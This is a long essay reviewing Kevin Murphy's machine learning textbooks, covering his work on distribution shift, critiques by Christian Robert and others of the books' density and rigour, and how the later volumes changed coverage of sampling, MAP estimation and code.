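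Many researchers had tried to make models ignore attributes like sex, because a model that relies on them can fail when their link to a disease changes. Sun and colleagues argue that ignoring these attributes discards useful information. If a disease is more common in men at a particular hospital, a patient's sex helps predict it there, provided the model uses that hospital's rates.

They tested this on CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The task was to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They trained on data in which effusion and sex were strongly correlated, then made 21 test distributions whose correlations ranged from strong in one direction to strong in the other. The unadapted model got steadily worse as the correlation moved away from its training value. Models designed to ignore sex performed about equally well throughout. The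 adapted model, which used batches of 512 unlabeled test images, outperformed them. In a similar test on colored digits, the advantage disappeared when the attribute and the label were unrelated, since the attribute then carried no information about the label.

These conditions favored the method, because the researchers created the shifts themselves by changing how often each combination occurred. On a set of online comments, where they did not control the shift, the adapted model's average accuracy was 85.0%, compared with 88.0% for ordinary training. The method also needs training data labeled with the extra attribute, and p(x | y, z) has to stay the same. Sun and colleagues say it is unlikely to help with covariate shift that has some other cause. Because the method also depends on calibration, they recalibrated the classifier with a multiclass version of Platt scaling before adapting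 it.

Murphy also covers other test-time adaptation methods, which update a model on unlabeled inputs without specifying what kind of shift has occurred. One, TENT, adjusts parts of a neural network to make its predictions more confident. That could be harmful at the clinic, where it would raise the 60% estimate when the correct probability is 12%.

### Testing reliability more broadly

Murphy also contributed to *Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a much larger project on reliability. The paper criticized the usual practice of measuring accuracy on test data from the same distribution as the training data. It defined a reliable model as one that works consistently across real-world settings, and divided reliability into representing the model's own uncertainty, generalizing to new conditions and adapting to new data. These abilities overlap heavily with the subjects of *Advanced Topics*,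 but Murphy was one of 26 authors, and the paper doesn't show how much of the framework was his.

The project tested models on ten types of task with 40 datasets, 26 of which were used to evaluate models on shifted data. One dataset contains retina scans for diagnosing an eye disease caused by diabetes. Compared with the training scans, the test scans come from a different country in one split and include more severe disease in another. Tran and colleagues added uncertainty methods, such as efficient forms of ensembling, to large pretrained networks to build one model for images and one for text, with up to a billion parameters. The two models set new records on many of the datasets without separate tuning for each task. Tran and colleagues also warned that methods that improve reliability on their own can make it worse in combination.

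Those results are for models from 2022, but diagnosis remains a problem. According to *CausalShift* (2026), people who use models rarely identify the cause of a shift before trying to adapt to it, and existing tools often require a complete causal diagram or data from several environments, which few users have. The paper proposes software that works without causal assumptions and adds specialized methods when users know more about the causes.

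*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) links causes of distribution shift, including selection bias and label shift, to particular safety problems. It argues that researchers can adapt methods from one field to the other where the two fields' definitions agree. Murphy's chapter would therefore be useful to a reader preparing for safety research.

### Who wrote the reliability material

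The acknowledgements on the website for *Probabilistic Machine Learning* credit Murphy's 24 helpers only with "various sections and chapters", so they don't show who wrote the material on reliability. The helpers include D'Amour and two other researchers on the subject, Balaji Lakshminarayanan, who co-wrote *Plex*, and Victor Veitch. *Beyond Invariance* builds on Veitch's work on spurious correlations. D'Amour and Veitch may have worked on the chapter on shift or the one on causality.

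Murphy sometimes credits co-authors of individual sections. In a March 2021 draft of the *Introduction*, a note under the heading "Transfer learning" lists Colin Raffel as co-author of that section. The website also thanks Qingyao Sun, lead author of *Beyond Invariance*, for taking part in a 2022 Google coding program connected with the book. Because several people worked on both the teaching and the research, it is difficult to separate Murphy's influence on the subject from that of his collaborators.

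A reading group on probabilistic machine learning covered distribution shift in February 2026. The slides, *Beyond the i.i.d. assumption* (García Meixide, 2026), have the same title as Murphy's chapter, and the notice for the next session lists Gaussian processes as chapter 18, as in *Advanced Topics*. But the slides cover whether clinical trial results apply to other patients, and a formula for how a regression model's error grows when its inputs shift. They do not mention Murphy's four types of shift, so the group appears to have taken the session's topic from his chapter more than its content.

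## Criticism of breadth and density, and what the later books changed

Murphy complained about narrow textbooks years before he published a broad one. In *Review of machine learning textbooks* (2005), he assessed nine books and drafts, two of which he admitted he had not read. He thought *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, was probably the best book on learning from labeled examples. But he found it too advanced, and too narrow because it left out Bayesian methods, time series and graphical models (diagrams of how variables depend on one another). He also thought it felt like "a cookbook of techniques rather than a unified presentation".

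Murphy's 2012 book has chapters on all three missing subjects. In the preface, he thanks his wife for her support over six years of work, so he probably started it about a year after the survey.

### One framework for many methods

In the blog post *Book Review*, a reader with graduate degrees in statistics and machine learning praises the *Introduction* for applying the same framework and notation across a very wide range of topics. The reader preordered the book and worked through it, so the review is better evidence than the endorsements on Murphy's website.

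The reviewer describes a pattern that recurs throughout the book. Murphy defines the probability that a model gives to each outcome, derives a loss from it, and shows how to minimize that loss. For a model that computes f(x) from an input x, the loss on one example is usually

loss = −log p(y | f(x))

For a yes-or-no label, this is the log score used to judge forecasts. For a numerical label with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, it reduces to the squared error (y − f(x))², apart from constants. The loss is the same whether f is a straight line or a neural network with many layers, so a student who understands logistic regression can move on to neural networks without learning a new reason for the loss.

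By the reviewer's count, Murphy spends more than forty pages on linear regression but under two on VC dimension and PAC learning, two ideas from the theory of how much data a learner needs. Some other textbooks give each of those a chapter. Murphy mentions many specialized topics only briefly, with a reference to the literature.

The reviewer approves of these choices and now uses the book as a first reference on machine learning. But someone with two relevant degrees can learn a lot from a short treatment that would confuse a beginner.

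### Too much in too little space

The statistician Christian Robert, who blogs as Xi'an, reviewed the 2012 book in two posts in October 2013, *machine learning [book review]* and *machine learning [book review, part 2]*. The book was the first on machine learning that he had read in detail. He thought it covered most or all of what he called statistics and praised its selection of references.

His main complaint was that "too much is introduced in too little space", which could confuse students. His examples came from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods for drawing samples from a distribution too complicated to calculate with directly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the slope of the distribution to make long moves to other plausible values. Reversible jump MCMC moves between models with different numbers of parameters, such as one with two clusters of patients and one with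 three. The 2012 book has half a page on each, which is hardly enough to teach students to use them.

Robert also found only one page on approximating the marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model M gives to the data D after averaging over its parameters:

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

Statisticians use the marginal likelihood to compare models. The machine part passed all three of its tests. A model in which every pass rate θ is equally plausible beforehand has a marginal likelihood of ∫ θ³ dθ, or 1/4. A model in which the pass rate is exactly 50% has a marginal likelihood of (1/2)³, or 1/8. The data therefore favor the first model by two to one.

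Most useful models have no such easy integral. Robert complained that Murphy wasted half of the page on the harmonic mean estimate, nicknamed the "worst Monte Carlo method ever". The method draws values of θ from the updated distribution, averages 1/p(D | θ), and takes the reciprocal. For the machine part, the true average is 4, which gives the right answer of 1/4. But values of θ near zero are rare in the sample and contribute enormous terms, so the variance is infinite and an estimate can stay far off even with many samples.

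Robert's complaint on this subject is a little harsh, because the chapter on Bayesian statistics in the 2012 book has another section of about five pages on computing the marginal likelihood.

Robert also found the mathematics loose in places. One example is Murphy's condition for the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a common form of MCMC that proposes a move and then accepts or rejects it. Murphy required that the proposals from all starting points together cover every value the target distribution allows. Robert pointed out that a sampler can meet this condition and still fail to reach some of those values. Suppose there are four values, and the sampler can move only between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4. The proposals together cover all four, but a sampler that starts at 1 never reaches 3.

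In another correction, he wrote that a difference between the maximum likelihood estimate and the posterior mean does not show that the prior was informative. This is true of the machine part, where the prior favored no pass rate over any other, yet the maximum likelihood estimate is 100% and the posterior mean is 80%.

Robert's more basic objection was that the opening chapter was confusing, because Murphy did not discuss the nature of errors and randomness or explain why anyone should use probabilistic models "since they are all wrong". The question is fair, since the book adopts probability as its foundation on the first page of its preface.

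Robert still judged the book favorably, calling it "a nice textbook for the appropriate course and a reference for many", and thought it could serve a master's program with no other statistics course. He specializes in simulation methods, so he wanted more on them than most of Murphy's readers would need. He said that the depth fell short for his own taste and courses, and that excellent books on computation already existed.

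### Reading a section on its own

The University of Edinburgh's *Books useful for MLPR*, a reading list for a machine learning course, warns that small sections of the *Introduction* can be hard to read in isolation, though it recommends the book as one of two main sources of supplementary reading. The list, which was written after the *Introduction* came out but before *Advanced Topics* did, describes the treatments in both volumes as succinct.

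This problem comes partly from the shared framework. If Murphy explains a symbol or an idea once and uses it for hundreds of pages, a student who opens the book at page 500 has missed the explanation. *Book Review* reports that the frequent references to earlier sections helped with this, but the reviewer read the whole book in order, unlike students on a course that assigns ten pages a week.

The Edinburgh teachers wrote their own notes for the course, in part so that they "don't have to load everything with probabilities from the start". They give this reason in their entry on Christopher Bishop's textbook, but it presumably applies to Murphy's too, since they say he takes the same approach. A student can learn to fit a line by minimizing squared error before hearing about normal distributions. This order gets a beginner to a working method sooner, though the later connections are easier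 to see in Murphy's.

### More pages for sampling

*Advanced Topics* largely addresses Robert's complaint about the brief treatment of sampling. The table compares approximate page counts, calculated from the starting pages in the two tables of contents.

| Subject | 2012 book | *Advanced Topics* |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Half a page | 8 |
| Reversible jump MCMC | Half a page | 3 |
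| Particle filters and related methods | 13 | 30 |
| Practical checks that MCMC has converged | 2 | 3 |
| Estimating the marginal likelihood by simulation | 1 | 1 |
| Learning the structure of a graph | 40 | 4 |
| Dirichlet processes and other nonparametric Bayesian models | 8 | 2 |

The section on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo now covers the underlying mechanics, the algorithm, and how to tune it and speed it up. The section on reversible jump has a worked example. Murphy also added about seven pages on sequential Monte Carlo samplers, which gradually turn samples from an easy distribution into samples from a hard one. Robert had listed a 2006 paper on that method, by Del Moral, Doucet and Jasra, among the recent work missing from the 2012 book.

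He had also remarked that the two chapters on simulation came late, as chapters 23 and 24 of 28. *Advanced Topics* covers simulation in chapters 11 to 13 of 36, before any of the chapters on prediction.

None of this shows that Murphy was responding to Robert. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo became much more popular in the decade after 2012, which was reason enough to give it more space. The section on estimating the marginal likelihood is still only about a page long, so that complaint still applies, although nearby sections cover related ways to compare models.

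Robert had a smaller complaint about the word "multinoulli", which he thought was a poor pun on Bernoulli's name. Murphy used it for the distribution of a single draw with several possible outcomes, such as one roll of a die. The word appears in two headings in the 2012 book's table of contents, but the matching heading in the first volume of *Probabilistic Machine Learning* uses the standard term "categorical".

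Murphy also added a section of about four pages on model checking to *Advanced Topics*. It covers methods such as the posterior predictive check, in which a researcher simulates data from a fitted model and looks for differences from the real data. This helps researchers find out how a model is wrong, which partly answers Robert's objection to the opening chapter, but it does not explain why they should choose a probabilistic model.

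### Point estimates are still the default

Robert's complaint about point estimates concerns a central part of the probabilistic approach. A maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the single most probable parameter value after updating on the data. Robert thought the 2012 book covered the dangers of MAP estimates fairly but still used them as the default.

The machine part example shows two of the dangers. After three passes, the updated distribution over the pass rate θ is proportional to θ³, which is highest at θ = 100%. The MAP estimate is therefore the same rash estimate that maximum likelihood gives, despite using a prior.

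The MAP estimate also depends on the scale. Suppose an engineer describes the same part by its log-odds of passing, log(θ/(1 − θ)), instead of by θ. Changing the scale stretches some regions and squeezes others, so the density becomes proportional to θ⁴(1 − θ), which peaks at 80%. The most probable value has moved from 100% to 80%, even though the data and prior beliefs are the same. The average prediction is the same on both scales.

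*Advanced Topics* has a section of about a page called "The MAP approximation and its problems", followed by more than 200 pages on better approximations, so a student who reads the volume will learn the alternatives to MAP thoroughly.

In the preface to *Probabilistic Machine Learning: An Introduction*, Murphy explains that an asterisk marks advanced material that an introductory course can skip. He puts one on the sections on Bayesian statistics, Bayesian linear regression and Bayesian logistic regression, but not on most of the sections on MAP estimation. In the 2012 book, the chapter on Bayesian statistics and both Bayesian regression sections had no asterisk.

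An introductory course that follows the asterisks would therefore teach MAP estimation and leave out most of the material on parameter uncertainty. This omission may be sensible, since those calculations are harder, but it makes Robert's complaint apply more strongly to the *Introduction* than to the book he reviewed.

### Background, code and corrections

For lack of space, Murphy omitted linear algebra and most of the background on optimization from the 2012 book. The *Introduction* has a chapter on each, totaling more than 90 pages. Zico Kolter helped write the chapter on linear algebra, and five other researchers helped with the one on optimization.

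These chapters save a student from having to find another book for the basics, but they come late and are more useful as a refresher than as a first course. The multivariate normal distribution, whose formula contains a matrix inverse, is on page 79 of the August 2021 draft, and the section on matrix inverses starts on page 241. *Book Review* adds that the book covers derivatives very briefly and does not teach integration, and that readers should already know calculus well.

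Murphy removed a practical obstacle in the new books by switching the code from Matlab to Python, which is free. The 2012 book's code was written for Matlab, a commercial program, though Octave, a free alternative, could run most of it. Robert did not try the code, "because it is MATLAB!" According to the website for *Probabilistic Machine Learning*, readers of the PDF can click a link beside a figure to open its code in a browser, then change a setting and run it again.

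*Book Review* reports a problem in the code for a mixture of experts, a model that combines several simpler ones. According to the website, readers may have to run a piece of code twice before it works.

Murphy wrote in the 2005 survey that he no longer trusted *Pattern Classification*, by Duda, Hart and Stork, because he had found several major errors in it. His own books have errors too, and he collects reports of them publicly on GitHub, with a separate page for *Advanced Topics*. *Book Review* notes several typos in the first printing of the *Introduction*, some of them in the mathematics. Other readers had already reported many of these, and Murphy's team fixed the new ones after the reviewer sent them in.

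The corrections go into free PDF drafts of both volumes. The latest drafts are from 18 April 2025, three years after the *Introduction* came out in print and more than a year and a half after *Advanced Topics* did. Readers stuck on a formula in a printed copy can check it against the draft.

Free drafts also spare readers the cost of the printed books. In 2005 Murphy objected to textbooks priced at $115 and $146. Penguin's Australian site lists the hardback of *Advanced Topics* at 340 Australian dollars.

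### A longer work with some shorter parts

The printed *Introduction* has 826 numbered pages and *Advanced Topics* has 1,360, so together they are nearly twice as long as the 2012 book. Murphy gave more room to the methods that Robert singled out. But much of the added space went to a fuller treatment of deep learning and to subjects without a section of their own in the 2012 book, such as calibration and distribution shift, so readers still meet a great many topics in quick succession. The extra length also doesn't resolve Edinburgh's complaint, because a longer section can depend just as heavily on earlier ones.

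Some subjects lost most of their space. The 2012 book has a 40-page chapter on learning the structure of a graphical model from data, such as which genes influence which others. The chapter on graph learning in *Advanced Topics* has about four pages. Part of the old material moved to other chapters. For example, relevance networks, which link variables that carry information about each other, are now in the chapter on information theory. The *Introduction* has a 20-page chapter on graph embeddings, but this covers a different problem, how to represent the nodes of a known graph as lists of numbers.

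Coverage of nonparametric Bayesian models, in which the number of clusters or other components can grow with the data, shrank from about eight pages on Dirichlet processes to a two-page chapter. Murphy publishes supplementary material for *Advanced Topics* online, and he may have moved the longer treatments there. He says the two new books keep nearly all of the 2012 content, but the printed chapters on these two subjects seem to contradict that. The 2012 book is the better choice for studying either subject in print.
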